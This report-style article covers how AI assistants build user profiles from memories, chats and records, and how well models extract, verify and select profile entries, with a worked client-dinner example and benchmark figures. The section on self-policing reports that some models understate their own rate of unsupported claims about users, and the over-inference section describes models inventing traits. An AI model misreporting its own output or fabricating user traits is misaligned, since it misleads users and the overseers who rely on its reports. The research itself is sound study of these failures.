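# Can language models use noisy, mixed user profiles to personalise recommendations and decisions?

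## What a user profile contains and what using it well requires

An AI assistant personalises its replies by using information it holds about each user, so two people who type the same request can get different answers. The best-known assistants (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude) run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so anything it is to take into account about a user must be in the prompt, the text it responds to. A user profile is all the information the assistant has about a person before the current request.

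Online shops and video sites have long built user profiles from clicks and purchases. An assistant's profile of a user is messier because it mixes this kind of data with private conversations, documents and the system's own guesses. Most of it is irrelevant to any given request, and some of it is wrong or out of date. How well language models handle that mixture matters more as people let assistants recommend things, choose for them and act on their behalf.

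### How assistants build profiles

A user profile contains records and attributes. A record is a raw trace of the user, such as a chat, purchase, rating or email. An attribute is a lasting statement that a person or system has drawn from records, such as "is vegetarian". Users state some attributes outright, and systems infer the rest from behaviour. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these explicit and implicit preferences, and notes that the explicit ones are informative but sparse.

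In late 2026, a user profile can draw on many sources. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance that the user writes), files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The form of the profile has also changed. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes that the system wrote during a chat, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". These notes went stale, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Dreaming*, its June 2026 announcement of the present system. A background process now reviews many conversations and updates a summary of the user over time, so that a coming trip to Singapore becomes a past one. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the summary as continuous prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. Users can read and correct it,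 though OpenAI warns that it omits some of what ChatGPT can draw on.

Claude saves separate topics during a conversation and, on paid plans, can also search old chats (Anthropic, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*). It keeps health, religion, politics and similar subjects out of its memory unless the user switches them on. Google relies more on records. Its Personal Intelligence feature, announced in January, connects Gemini to a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data if the user agrees (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). In November, Google added Google Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app to the sources for AI Mode, the conversational side of Google Search (Stein, 2026, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*). Profiles can also move between companies. A Google tool lets users paste into Gemini a block of text that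 another assistant has written about them (Gaertner, 2026, *A Durable Synthesis of You*).

Profile information can enter the prompt in two ways. The system may insert it before the user has typed anything. In May 2025 the software developer Simon Willison reported that ChatGPT did this, putting a detailed summary of earlier conversations at the start of every new chat. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025) described each section of that text, including the saved notes, which were a plain dated list with entries such as "The user lives in Seattle". Alternatively, the model can fetch material when it needs it through a tool call, sending a query to another program that searches the store and returns what it finds as text. Selecting stored entries for the prompt, usually by their similarity in words or meaning to the request, is called retrieval.

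*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 could take in a million tokens (pieces of words) at once, but that a user's emails and photos often exceed this limit by orders of magnitude. Google therefore needs to select and condense the data, which Venkatachary calls "context packing". This means the data has often been filtered before the model chooses what to use from it, and the model cannot use what was left out.

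### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for a close look at real entries. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, nearly all from Europe and the United States, who obtained their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them. Sixty-five of the histories contained memory entries, 2,050 in all. The researchers traced each entry to the user message that triggered it and searched that message for words such as "remember", "store" or "note that". They found such words in 84 messages (4%), and ChatGPT had created the other 96% of entries without an explicit request.

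That search would miss users who asked for the same thing in other words, so the true share may be lower, but probably not by much. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched for such commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and classed 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates as automatic. Their 766 users lived in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both studies concern the older saved notes. The system of June 2026 relies even less on explicit requests.

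Dash and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify the entries, and it found psychological information in 52% of them. Nearly three quarters of these recorded a desire, which in the researchers' scheme includes preferences, wishes and goals, and 14% recorded an emotion. The model's labels matched the researchers' 93% of the time on a sample that two of them labelled themselves. The high share of desires should help with recommendations, provided that users actually have those desires.

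The study's best-known figure, that 84% of memories are grounded in what the user had said, is weak evidence that those memories are true of the user, because it measures only shared words. It is the average share of an entry's words that also occur somewhere in the user's full history, including earlier memory entries. The overlap with the triggering message alone is 47%. A more informative test used GPT-4o as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, to rate how well the full history supported each entry. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings are unfair to ChatGPT, because the judge did not see files that users had uploaded.

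Some of the weakly supported entries are over-inferences, meaning they state something about the user that the evidence does not support. For example, one user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and the profile recorded "User likes Nirvana". Zaman and Hoque found a related error in health matters, where a question about a passing symptom was recorded as a lasting trait, such as a "persistent dry cough". An entry can also be accurate but useless. For example, the judge rated one entry as directly stated, but it says only that the user "has reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model".

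### Five kinds of noise

That last note is an irrelevant entry, or distractor, which may be true but has no bearing on the current request. Venkatachary gives the example of a coffee-shop enthusiast who asks Gemini for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary full of coffee shops. He calls this tunnel vision; the usual term is over-personalisation, the use of a profile entry where the request or situation does not call for it. Whether an entry is relevant depends on the request. The user's profession, for example, is irrelevant to planning a holiday but essential for a CV, so no one can clear a profile of distractors in advance.

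Wrong or misattributed profile entries are false regardless of what the user requests. Venkatachary warns that Gemini may infer from a ticket receipt that a user likes heavy metal when the tickets were a present for a brother. It may also recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day. Woodward gives the example of a parent who has hundreds of photos from a golf course but does not care for golf and goes there for a son. In each case the record is genuine, but the inference drawn from it about the user is wrong.

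A profile can contain outdated entries, which were once true but no longer are. For example, Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. Google cautions that Gemini's answers may not change until days after a user deletes the email or photo an entry came from.

User profiles can contain contradictory entries. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT’s memory works* quotes a statement that ChatGPT's saved memories could conflict with one another. Corrections can add to the problem. Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) reported that Google Search users will be able to reply "I'm no longer a vegetarian". Unless the system then finds and retires the old entry, the profile contains both.

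Repeated entries can make one remark look like several independent ones. A single restaurant booking may enter a profile three times, through an email, a calendar and a card payment. Dash and colleagues also suspect that old memories shape new ones. In the ChatGPT data, the overlap between entries and their context rose from 70% to 84% once the context included material from earlier conversations. A longer context would raise the overlap anyway, so this is only weak evidence.

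### The task, with a client dinner as the example

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) defines the task broadly enough to cover all five. The input is a pair (q, P), where q is the request and P = {p₁, …, pₖ} is a profile of k entries. Each entry pᵢ has a correct label gᵢ, which is Apply if the answer to this request should reflect the entry and Suppress if it should not. The model may produce its own labels, an answer r, or both. A good answer follows the correct labels. Jang and colleagues wrote the definition for preferences, but it works equally well for facts and raw records.

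Suppose a user asks, "Find me a restaurant for dinner with a client on Thursday." The profile has twelve entries, and the model receives only the text in the second column.

| No. | Entry | Record behind it | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vegetarian | Chat, 2023 | Apply | Old, but costly to ignore |
| 2 | Ordered a ribeye steak | Receipt for two, last month | Suppress | Perhaps the guest's order |
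| 3 | Peanut allergy | Question about a nephew | Suppress | Misattributed |
| 4 | Up to £60 a head for client meals | User's instruction, this year | Apply | Limits the choice |
| 5 | Java developer | Several chats | Suppress | Irrelevant |
| 6 | Creative | Guess from a chat about a logo | Suppress | Irrelevant and vague |
| 7 | Lives and works in central Manchester | Calendar, this year | Apply | Sets the location |
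| 8 | Lives in Bristol | Chat, 2022 | Suppress | Outdated, contradicts 7 |
| 9 | Does not eat meat | Summary of the chat behind 1 | Apply | Repeats 1 |
| 10 | Prefers quiet restaurants | Chat, last year | Apply | Suits a business talk |
| 11 | Training for a marathon | Chat, this spring | Suppress | Irrelevant |
| 12 | Has a cat | Pet-food order | Suppress | Irrelevant |

The label of entry 1 is open to dispute. If the user has gone back to eating meat, a restaurant with good vegetarian dishes is only a minor inconvenience, but if they haven't, a steakhouse would spoil their evening with the client. This favours the label Apply, meaning that the restaurant should have good vegetarian dishes but need not be purely vegetarian. One could also argue that the assistant should ask the user, but the two-label scheme doesn't include that option.

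Without the dates and origins in the third column, several of these labels would be guesswork. Entries 1 and 2 conflict if their dates are missing. With dates but no origins, a rule that favours the newest entry would recommend a steakhouse to a vegetarian, whereas the receipt for two shows that the steak may have been someone else's. The user has moved between Bristol and Manchester, and only the order of the entries shows in which direction. The origins also show that entries 1 and 9 are a single piece of evidence. The allergy is the most awkward case. A careful assistant that sees only the words "peanut allergy" should apply them because the risk is grave, but the correct label is Suppress. The model can therefore reason well and still be wrong because it lacks information that the system once had.

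Assistants preserve some of this context. ChatGPT's notes in 2025 were dated, and Claude links to the old chats it finds by search. But a summary of many conversations can easily omit which conversation each remark came from, and a profile pasted in from another company comes without the records behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic also both tell users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memories that came from it, so an attribute can remain after its source is gone.

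### Measuring the selection

Suppose a model selects entries 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and four of the six are relevant. Precision, the share of selected entries that are relevant, is 4/6, or 0.67. Recall, the share of relevant entries that the model selected, is 4/5, or 0.80, because the model missed the preference for quiet. Neither number is enough on its own, since a model that selects all twelve entries has perfect recall but a precision of 5/12, or 0.42.

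Jang and colleagues compute recall for each label. Apply Recall is the 0.80 just given. Suppress Recall is the share of Suppress entries that the model leaves out, which here is 5/7, or 0.71. Their Selectivity Score is the harmonic mean of the two, about 0.75 here. The score drops sharply if either recall is low.

Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two sets of labels, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The model and the table agree on four Apply entries and five Suppress entries, so the observed agreement is 9/12, or 0.75. The model marks half of the entries Apply, and the table marks 5/12. If the two sets of labels were independent, they would agree on Apply with probability 1/2 × 5/12 and on Suppress with probability 1/2 × 7/12, for a total chance agreement of 0.50. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement,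 which gives (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters because distractors dominate most profiles. If 95 entries in 100 are irrelevant, a model that ignores the profile by marking every entry Suppress agrees with the correct labels 95% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

Repeated entries distort these figures. If entries 9 and 1 are merged, the same selection has a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 3/4, both lower than before, because one correctly selected fact had been counted twice. The measures also don't account for the consequences of an error, so overlooking the wish for quiet counts as much as overlooking the budget.

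The answer needs a separate score because a model may label an entry correctly and then ignore the label when writing the answer. Jang and colleagues have an LLM judge give each answer two ratings from 1 to 10. The Preference Fulfillment Rate measures how far the answer reflects the Apply entries, and the Preference Leakage Rate measures how far it reflects the Suppress entries. An assistant that recommends a quiet Italian restaurant near the Manchester office, with good vegetarian dishes at £50 a head, would score very high on fulfillment. If it also praises the nut-free kitchen and the creative décor, its leakage score rises too.

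## Extracting traits from chats and other records

The peanut allergy in the client-dinner profile belonged to a nephew, and the label "creative" was a guess from one chat about a logo. Both errors arose during extraction, the step that turns records into attributes, before the user asked for a restaurant.

### From conversation to attribute

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) described a complete extraction procedure and had people check its output. They used 550 conversations from 50 real users in WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges with ChatGPT. They told users apart only by a scrambled internet address, so some of these "users" may be households or offices.

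The system processes each conversation separately, splitting any longer than 50,000 characters into pieces. It then prompts a language model, here Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to list the user's attributes from each piece, with a reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each attribute. The instructions are to use only the user's own messages, list lasting traits rather than passing ones, and make the list exhaustive, with inference encouraged.

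Next, the system discards every attribute with a confidence below 0.4. The prompt describes scores from 0.3 to 0.59 as "weakly implied or uncertain", so this lenient cut-off keeps many attributes that the model rated as weak.

The system then merges duplicates. A small program converts each attribute into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups attributes whose vectors are close (a cosine similarity of about 0.7, where 1 means the same direction). The system keeps the most central attribute of each group and combines the group's confidence scores, discounting evidence that is not independent. "Vegetarian" and "does not eat meat" from the client-dinner profile would probably merge, and the discount should stop one remark from counting twice.

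To test the output, three paid annotators read conversations from 77 users and rated 1,983 attributes as "makes sense", "maybe" or "doesn't make sense". Forty-seven of the users came from WildChat and 30 from three synthetic datasets that researchers had generated for earlier tests. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of problematic attributes was 22% higher in real conversations than in synthetic ones. This is probably because synthetic conversations are written around the traits a system is supposed to find, whereas real people mostly want help with tasks such as writing a cover letter or code.

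The annotators agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.314. They also didn't know the users, so they could judge whether a conversation supported an attribute but not whether the attribute was true.

They flagged 1,225 attributes as uncertain or wrong, and GPT-5.4 sorted these by cause. Overgeneralisation accounted for 53.9%. For example, the model inferred from a single translation request that a user "is learning French". Another 20.3% lacked evidence in the excerpt. In 16.1% of cases, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, as when it inferred five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter. A further 6.0% described only the user's current task. One sample profile describes a developer as "trying to extract text from docx files", which may have been true only briefly.

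The design of the procedure explains some of these errors. The model was told to infer freely and exhaustively, which leads to weak guesses, and it saw one conversation at a time, so it could not tell a habit from a one-off. Zhang and colleagues ran the extraction only on Llama 3.3 because the stronger commercial models would have cost too much on very long histories. The error rates therefore describe one older model with one permissive prompt.

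### Do confidence scores help?

A system could instead compare each new attribute with those it has already stored. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) describes one that does this, also built on Llama 3.3 70B. When it derives a new statement about the user, it searches for similar earlier statements and revises them and their confidence scores using the new evidence. Eighteen people ran it on their last 200 emails and judged a sample of the statements it made about them.

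They rated 76% of the statements correct. The figure was 73% or 74% without the search, or without both search and revision, so these steps made no clear difference to accuracy. The search did improve the confidence scores. It lowered the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the statement is correct, 0 if not), from 0.36 to 0.17, where lower is better. But a system that gave every statement the same 76% confidence would score about 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24), so the confidence scores did little to separate correct statements from incorrect ones.

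Most of the miscalibration was underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence. But one participant found that the system had inferred a personal interest from a phishing email and given it fairly high confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence may be learned rhetoric rather than a measure of its own uncertainty, which could explain such cases. Zhang and colleagues treat their cut-off of 0.4 only as a coarse first filter.

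### Verifying attributes before storing them

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a verifier, a second program that reads an attribute beside the relevant excerpt and accepts or rejects it. They tested five language models as verifiers, first with a simple prompt containing the annotators' instructions, then with a detailed one that described common errors, such as generalising from an isolated request. They also trained RoBERTa, a small and much older language model, on the annotators' labels. Precision is the share of rejected attributes that were unsound, recall is the share of unsound attributes that the verifier rejected, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

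| Verifier | F1, simple prompt | Precision, detailed prompt | Recall, detailed prompt | F1, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.324 | 0.564 | 0.425 | 0.484 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.758 | 0.585 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.511 | 0.461 | 0.973 | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.549 | 0.476 | 0.932 | 0.630 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.532 | 0.496 | 0.877 | 0.634 |
| RoBERTa (trained, no prompt) | – | 0.591 | 0.926 | 0.726 |

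Judging by the published scores, about 35 in every 100 test attributes were unsound. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 34 of these, but also about 40 sound ones. The trained classifier rejected 33 unsound attributes and about 22 sound ones. With the simple prompt, the models' accuracy was between 64% and 68%, close to the 65% they would have scored by accepting every attribute.

RoBERTa had an advantage because it had learned from the same three annotators whose labels determined the scores. Its lead shows that a model can learn their standard of evidence from examples, and that this standard is hard to convey in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether the classifier would suit other users or annotators.

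Rejected attributes can be revised instead of discarded. In a small trial on 250 attributes, Zhang and colleagues sent the ones that RoBERTa had flagged back to the extraction model for revision. The average acceptance rate among human judges rose from 58% to above 90%. That is a large gain for little extra work, but revision can make an attribute acceptable by making it trivial. For example, "Once asked for a French translation" would be accepted as accurate but would be almost useless for personalisation.

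### What extraction misses

An acceptance rate also leaves out whatever the model failed to extract. Measuring omissions requires knowing the full truth about the user, so most of this work uses invented people. For *PersonaBench*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) created 15 test characters with chats between friends, chats with an AI assistant and purchase histories. They instructed a model to reveal each attribute subtly. One character, for instance, reveals his favourite composer by telling a friend that Hans Zimmer's scores make a traffic jam feel like an adventure. The researchers then mixed in material that revealed nothing, up to 70% of the total, and asked 582 questions such as "Which city was I born in?"

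The systems first had to retrieve the right documents. With half of the material irrelevant, the best search program found only 32.5% of what was needed, and the best complete system recovered 27.7% of the correct answers. When Tan and colleagues supplied the right documents directly, the models still recovered only 43–50% of the answers. The four language models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so these figures are out of date, but they show that the systems had trouble both finding the evidence and extracting answers from it.

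Newer models have largely overcome the second failure for single facts. *P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) scatters more than 10,000 facts about 100 invented people through message and calendar logs. The logs only hint at each fact. An illness, for example, may appear as pharmacy visits and co-payments but is never named. Five models, given the entire logs without retrieval, scored 76–95% on facts from one app and 58–86% on facts that required both apps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on each type.

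Scores fell to 47–75% when the question concerned a broader pattern, such as a person's motives or the professional identity that connects their teaching, grant and contract work. In 65% of the errors, the model left out a fact that the conclusion needed, and in another 29% it mentioned relevant evidence but did not draw the inference. Brown and colleagues asked each question three times. Sonnet earned full marks on all three attempts for only 32% of the pattern questions, and no other model exceeded 6%. These figures are lower than the average scores partly because the averages appear to include partial credit.

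Noise also affected results differently in the two benchmarks. In PersonaBench, more irrelevant material steadily lowered performance. Brown and colleagues raised the irrelevant share of their logs from half to about 71%, close to PersonaBench's maximum, and accuracy fell only from 51.2% to 50.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding decoys, which look relevant but concern someone other than the user, had just as little effect. The obvious explanation is that noise mainly harms search, and these models read everything instead of searching. The newer models may also be better readers. Brown and colleagues tested noise only on their harder tasks, not on recovering single facts.

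### Purchases and posts

Purchases are harder to interpret than conversations because the user says nothing about them. *UserGPT Technical Report* (Xuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) simulated several years of shopping, food delivery and travel for invented customers of Chinese platforms. Models had to infer 18 tags from the logs, including life stage, children, occupation and spending level. Qwen3.6-Plus was the best general model, with an average accuracy of 0.733. It scored only 0.597 on household questions, such as the number and ages of children.

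The records themselves cause some of the difficulty. Sellers put search terms into product titles, so a buyer of "wet wipes for pregnant women" may look pregnant and a buyer of a "student desk lamp" may look like a student. Presents bought for other people also mislead the models. A child's age has to be worked out from dated purchases, and the models often miscalculated how many years had passed. To correct for the misleading titles, Xuan and colleagues had a small model reduce each one to its core, which also more than halved the length of the text.

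They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, UserGPT, on further simulated histories. It scored 0.731, against 0.504 for the model they started from, and matched a far larger general model. Before a final round of reinforcement learning (training by reward), it had scored 0.733. However, the same simulator produced both its training data and the test, which gives it an advantage. Reviewers also threw out every case that any of them found ambiguous, which makes the test easier than real life in that respect.

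*StreamProfileBench* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses 120,000 posts from more than 7,000 real users, rather than invented ones, of five Chinese social platforms. A model reads a user's posts in batches, updates a written profile, and predicts which topic tags the user will put on the next batch. It picks from a pool in which a quarter of the tags are correct, and must pick as many tags as there are correct ones, so random guessing would find about 25% of them. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3 Flash, found 52%, while Llama 3.1 8B found 25%. Predicting someone's next interest is harder than describing their present ones, and even a perfect profile would not allow a perfect score. Still, these results on real people are well below what the same generation of models achieves on planted facts.

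### Over-inference

Besides omitting traits, which makes a profile less useful, a model can infer too much, which makes the profile false. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tests how common this over-inference is. Its benchmark, MirageBench, contains 150 invented users. A model learns three facts about each user, for example that they are a software engineer at a startup, went rock climbing last weekend and have a cat that knocked over the coffee. It then performs six tasks for that user, such as choosing a birthday gift or writing a dating profile.

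An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, extracted all 143,616 claims about the user from the answers of 12 models and sorted them into four categories. A human annotator who could not see the judge's labels chose the same category for 90% of a sample of 400 claims (kappa = 0.863).

| Category | Basis for the claim | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The user said it | Enjoys rock climbing, from the weekend trip | 25.9% |
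| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what the user said | May be a night owl, from a message about watching anime until 4 a.m. | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | What is typical of a group | Has a modern, functional apartment, from being a software engineer | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | Nothing | Wants a partner with a passion for adventure, from the climbing and the cat | 31.1% |

The over-inference rate is the share of claims in the last two categories. It ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, with a mean of 41.6%. Outright invention was about three times as common as stereotyping. Still, the over-inference rate was higher for people who fitted the common image of their occupation (44.8%) than for people who defied it (37.0%), such as a kindergarten teacher who lifts 500 pounds. All 12 models showed this gap. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that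 several leading models also treat a passage's style as a sign of its author's age.

The 41.6% figure depends heavily on what the user asked for. The rate was 57.8% for descriptions of the user's home, 48.2% for letters of recommendation, close to 40% for guesses about what stresses the user and for weekend itineraries, 28.5% for dating profiles and 27.0% for gifts. A stated hobby can suggest a gift, but three facts about work, climbing and a cat don't indicate what furniture the user has. The home prompt, "Describe what you think my apartment/home looks like", openly invites a guess. The judge also counted claims that the task presupposed, such as that a user who asks for a weekend itinerary is planning a trip. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes their rate an upper limit for such tasks.

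The line between "reasonable" and "stereotype" is also debatable. Calling someone a night owl after one late night counts as reasonable here, but Zhang and colleagues' annotators might well have called it an overgeneralisation.

When Sun and colleagues simply asked models to list what they could infer from the three facts, the judge found only 0.7–4.6% of the statements incorrect. The comparison with 41.6% is imperfect, because a claim can lack support without being incorrect, but it suggests that the task's format causes much of the invention, since a letter of recommendation has to praise something. This is fairly good news for systems that build profiles, provided that they extract attributes from the user's own words and never from the assistant's earlier answers.

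### Can a model police itself?

The easiest safeguard would be to have each model check its own claims. Sun and colleagues asked the 12 models to sort the claims in their own answers into the same four categories. Qwen3-8B labelled 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, while the judge labelled 48.7%, the highest. Kimi-K2.5 labelled 58.2% of its own claims this way, and the judge labelled 43.1%. The rank correlation between self-reported and judged rates was −0.60, so models that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it by the judge's count. With only 12 models, some from the same family, this estimate is very uncertain (95% interval from −0.90 to +0.06), and the true correlation could be close to zero. Even so, a low self-reported rate is no reason to prefer one model to another.

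Self-audits work better for comparing answers from one model. Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's audit could identify which of its own answers had above-average over-inference. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.83 on area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the larger ones were near 0.8. A developer could use a model's self-audit to decide which of its answers to check first. Lengthy self-criticism is a poor guide to accuracy, though. In the study of authors' ages, the model that explained its own mistakes at greatest length was also the least accurate and the most confident.

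### How guesses pile up

When an assistant has memory, an unsupported guess about a user can persist beyond the answer it appeared in. Sun and colleagues ran a pilot in which each model kept a structured profile of a user through eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth, and Claude Opus 4.6's grew from 15.5 to 104.5. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed between 0.4% and 5% of their entries per round. GPT-5.4 nano ended with 15 attributes because it replaced most of its profile every round, so it kept few of its earlier entries.

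The pilot used only two invented people. Its prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so the growth was partly a result of following instructions. The same prompt allowed corrections, yet Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in round two and kept the entry after the user, in round seven, described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun".

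Users may not correct errors in the record either. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), participants held 30 sessions with an assistant and were told not to state eight of their personal attributes. By the end, three to six of the eight could still be inferred. The assistant mentioned or presupposed these attributes about four times as often when it had access to memory, and in most cases the user let the mention pass. A system that takes silence for agreement would count each of these cases as confirmation, even if the inference was wrong.

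### Which inferences users might welcome

An assistant may still have reason to store more than what users say outright. Users may never state their children's ages or a taste for quiet restaurants, and recommendations would be poorer without these details. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked users about such inferences. They adapted the method of Shaikh and colleagues to exported ChatGPT histories and showed 18 regular users a total of 215 inferences about themselves.

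Participants were usually curious and interested rather than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted, and participants tended to want them corrected or deleted. Others were accurate, but participants saw no reason for the system to know them or wanted them hidden. Some participants accepted accurate inferences as long as they could restrict who used them. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the company that runs the assistant using them. The 18 participants had agreed to have their chat history analysed, so they were probably more relaxed about such things than most people, and discomfort may well be greater in the wider population.

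Whether users welcome an inference therefore depends on where it ends up as well as on its accuracy. Someone who asks an assistant to imagine their apartment can dismiss a wrong guess. If the same guess enters the profile as a fact, it may affect furniture recommendations for months without the user knowing why. Sun and colleagues propose that systems label every stored statement as stated by the user, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence, and treat inferences without a link as hypotheses. Under that scheme, the assistant arranging the client dinner could have traced the peanut allergy to a question about a nephew.

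## Picking out the facts that bear on the choice

Even in an accurate profile, most entries are irrelevant to a given request, like the cat and the marathon training in the client-dinner example. The system has to select the entries that should change the answer, and most systems start by retrieving the ones most similar to the request.

### What similarity search measures

Keyword search, usually with the BM25 formula, scores each entry by the words it shares with the request, giving rare words more weight. Embedding search turns the request and every entry into vectors, as when merging duplicate attributes, and ranks the entries by cosine similarity, so it can match "doctor" with "physician". Both methods roughly measure whether an entry is about the same subject as the request, but not whether it would change the answer.

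*Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants "relaxing movies for Friday night". One record contains the words "Friday night" but reveals a taste for suspense, and another expresses a wish to unwind but is worded differently from the request. Keyword search ranks the suspense record first, although the other is more useful. In the client-dinner profile, the steak receipt would probably rank high because it is about food. "Lives and works in central Manchester" has little in common with a request for a restaurant, yet the assistant can't choose a location without it.

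Some relevant entries have no visible connection to the request. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) lists several requests where this happens. A good workout routine depends on the user's age, and nacho toppings may depend on their religion. The right formula for entropy depends on the user's field, since physics and information theory use different ones. The user may have revealed these facts in conversations about other topics.

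Okite and colleagues suggest that embedding models' bias towards shared subjects comes from their training, though they did not test this by retraining a model. Contriever, a widely used embedding model, learned to give similar vectors to passages from the same document and dissimilar vectors to other passages. Passages from one document usually share a subject. A remark about school exams and a request for a workout would rarely come from the same document, so this training would not teach the model to give them similar vectors.

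*Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) calls similarity "a proxy for the wrong quantity" and proposes that a system retrieve a past message only if it makes the answer more correct. This criterion is close to the Apply label in the client-dinner table. It defines relevance better than similarity does, but it is harder to use because the system must estimate a message's effect before it knows the right answer.

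Selecting facts by similarity is still better than not selecting them. *EXACT* (2026) compared attributes chosen by similarity to each request with one fixed set for every request. The test measured how often the attributes strengthened a model's preference for the summary that people had chosen over the one they had rejected. With Llama 3.1 8B, attributes chosen by similarity did this 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the fixed set. Two other small models showed similar gains.

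### Where people and models disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested selection directly, using attributes extracted from 47 WildChat users. They paired these with 41 requests from LIMA, a collection of human-written instructions, which gave 3,969 attribute–prompt pairs. Three annotators and five language models judged each pair. They were told to mark an attribute as relevant if it would affect the response in any way.

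Each annotator marked about 20% of the attributes as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.43 between annotators, 0.60 between models and 0.30 between models and annotators. The models therefore judge relevance similarly to each other but differently from people, so a second model is unlikely to catch the first one's mistakes.

Measured against the annotators' majority vote, keyword search had an F1 of 0.243 and embedding search 0.384. Marking every attribute as relevant would score about 0.30, so keyword search did worse than not filtering. The prompted models did better, but none exceeded 0.515.

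Zhang and colleagues then trained two small models on the human labels. One was RoBERTa, the older model they had also used to verify attributes. The other was Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, which they trained by reinforcement learning. For each training example, it gave five answers with its reasoning and received a reward based on the majority label. Its F1 rose from 0.417 to 0.641.

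The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 18 in every 100 test attributes were relevant. The table shows what each model would do with 100 such attributes.

| Model | Relevant, kept | Relevant, missed | Irrelevant, kept | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 0 | 47 | 0.426 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 | 3 | 29 | 0.474 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 15 | 3 | 28 | 0.488 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 1 | 30 | 0.514 |
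| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 3 | 25 | 0.515 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 17 | 1 | 46 | 0.417 |
| RoBERTa, trained | 11 | 7 | 7 | 0.606 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 12 | 6 | 8 | 0.641 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 selects about 15 attributes that are relevant to the answer and about 25 that are not. The trained Qwen model selects about 12 relevant attributes and about 8 irrelevant ones. Claude's accuracy is 72%, lower than the 82% it would have scored by marking every attribute irrelevant, while the trained model reaches 87%.

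The trained model's shorter, cleaner selection misses twice as many relevant attributes as Claude's. F1 counts all omissions equally, but a user would care more about serious ones. If one of the six missed attributes is an allergy, Claude's longer selection is safer, provided that the model writing the answer can ignore the irrelevant attributes in it.

Models seem to select too many attributes because they treat any conceivable connection as relevant. In one example, the user asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, and the attribute was "The user is a creative individual". The untrained Qwen model marked it relevant because a creative person might appreciate more examples or a link to composing. After training, the model's reasoning included the same idea but concluded that a basic definition would not change. Refining the prompt helped much less than training,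 and Zhang and colleagues report only marginal gains from it.
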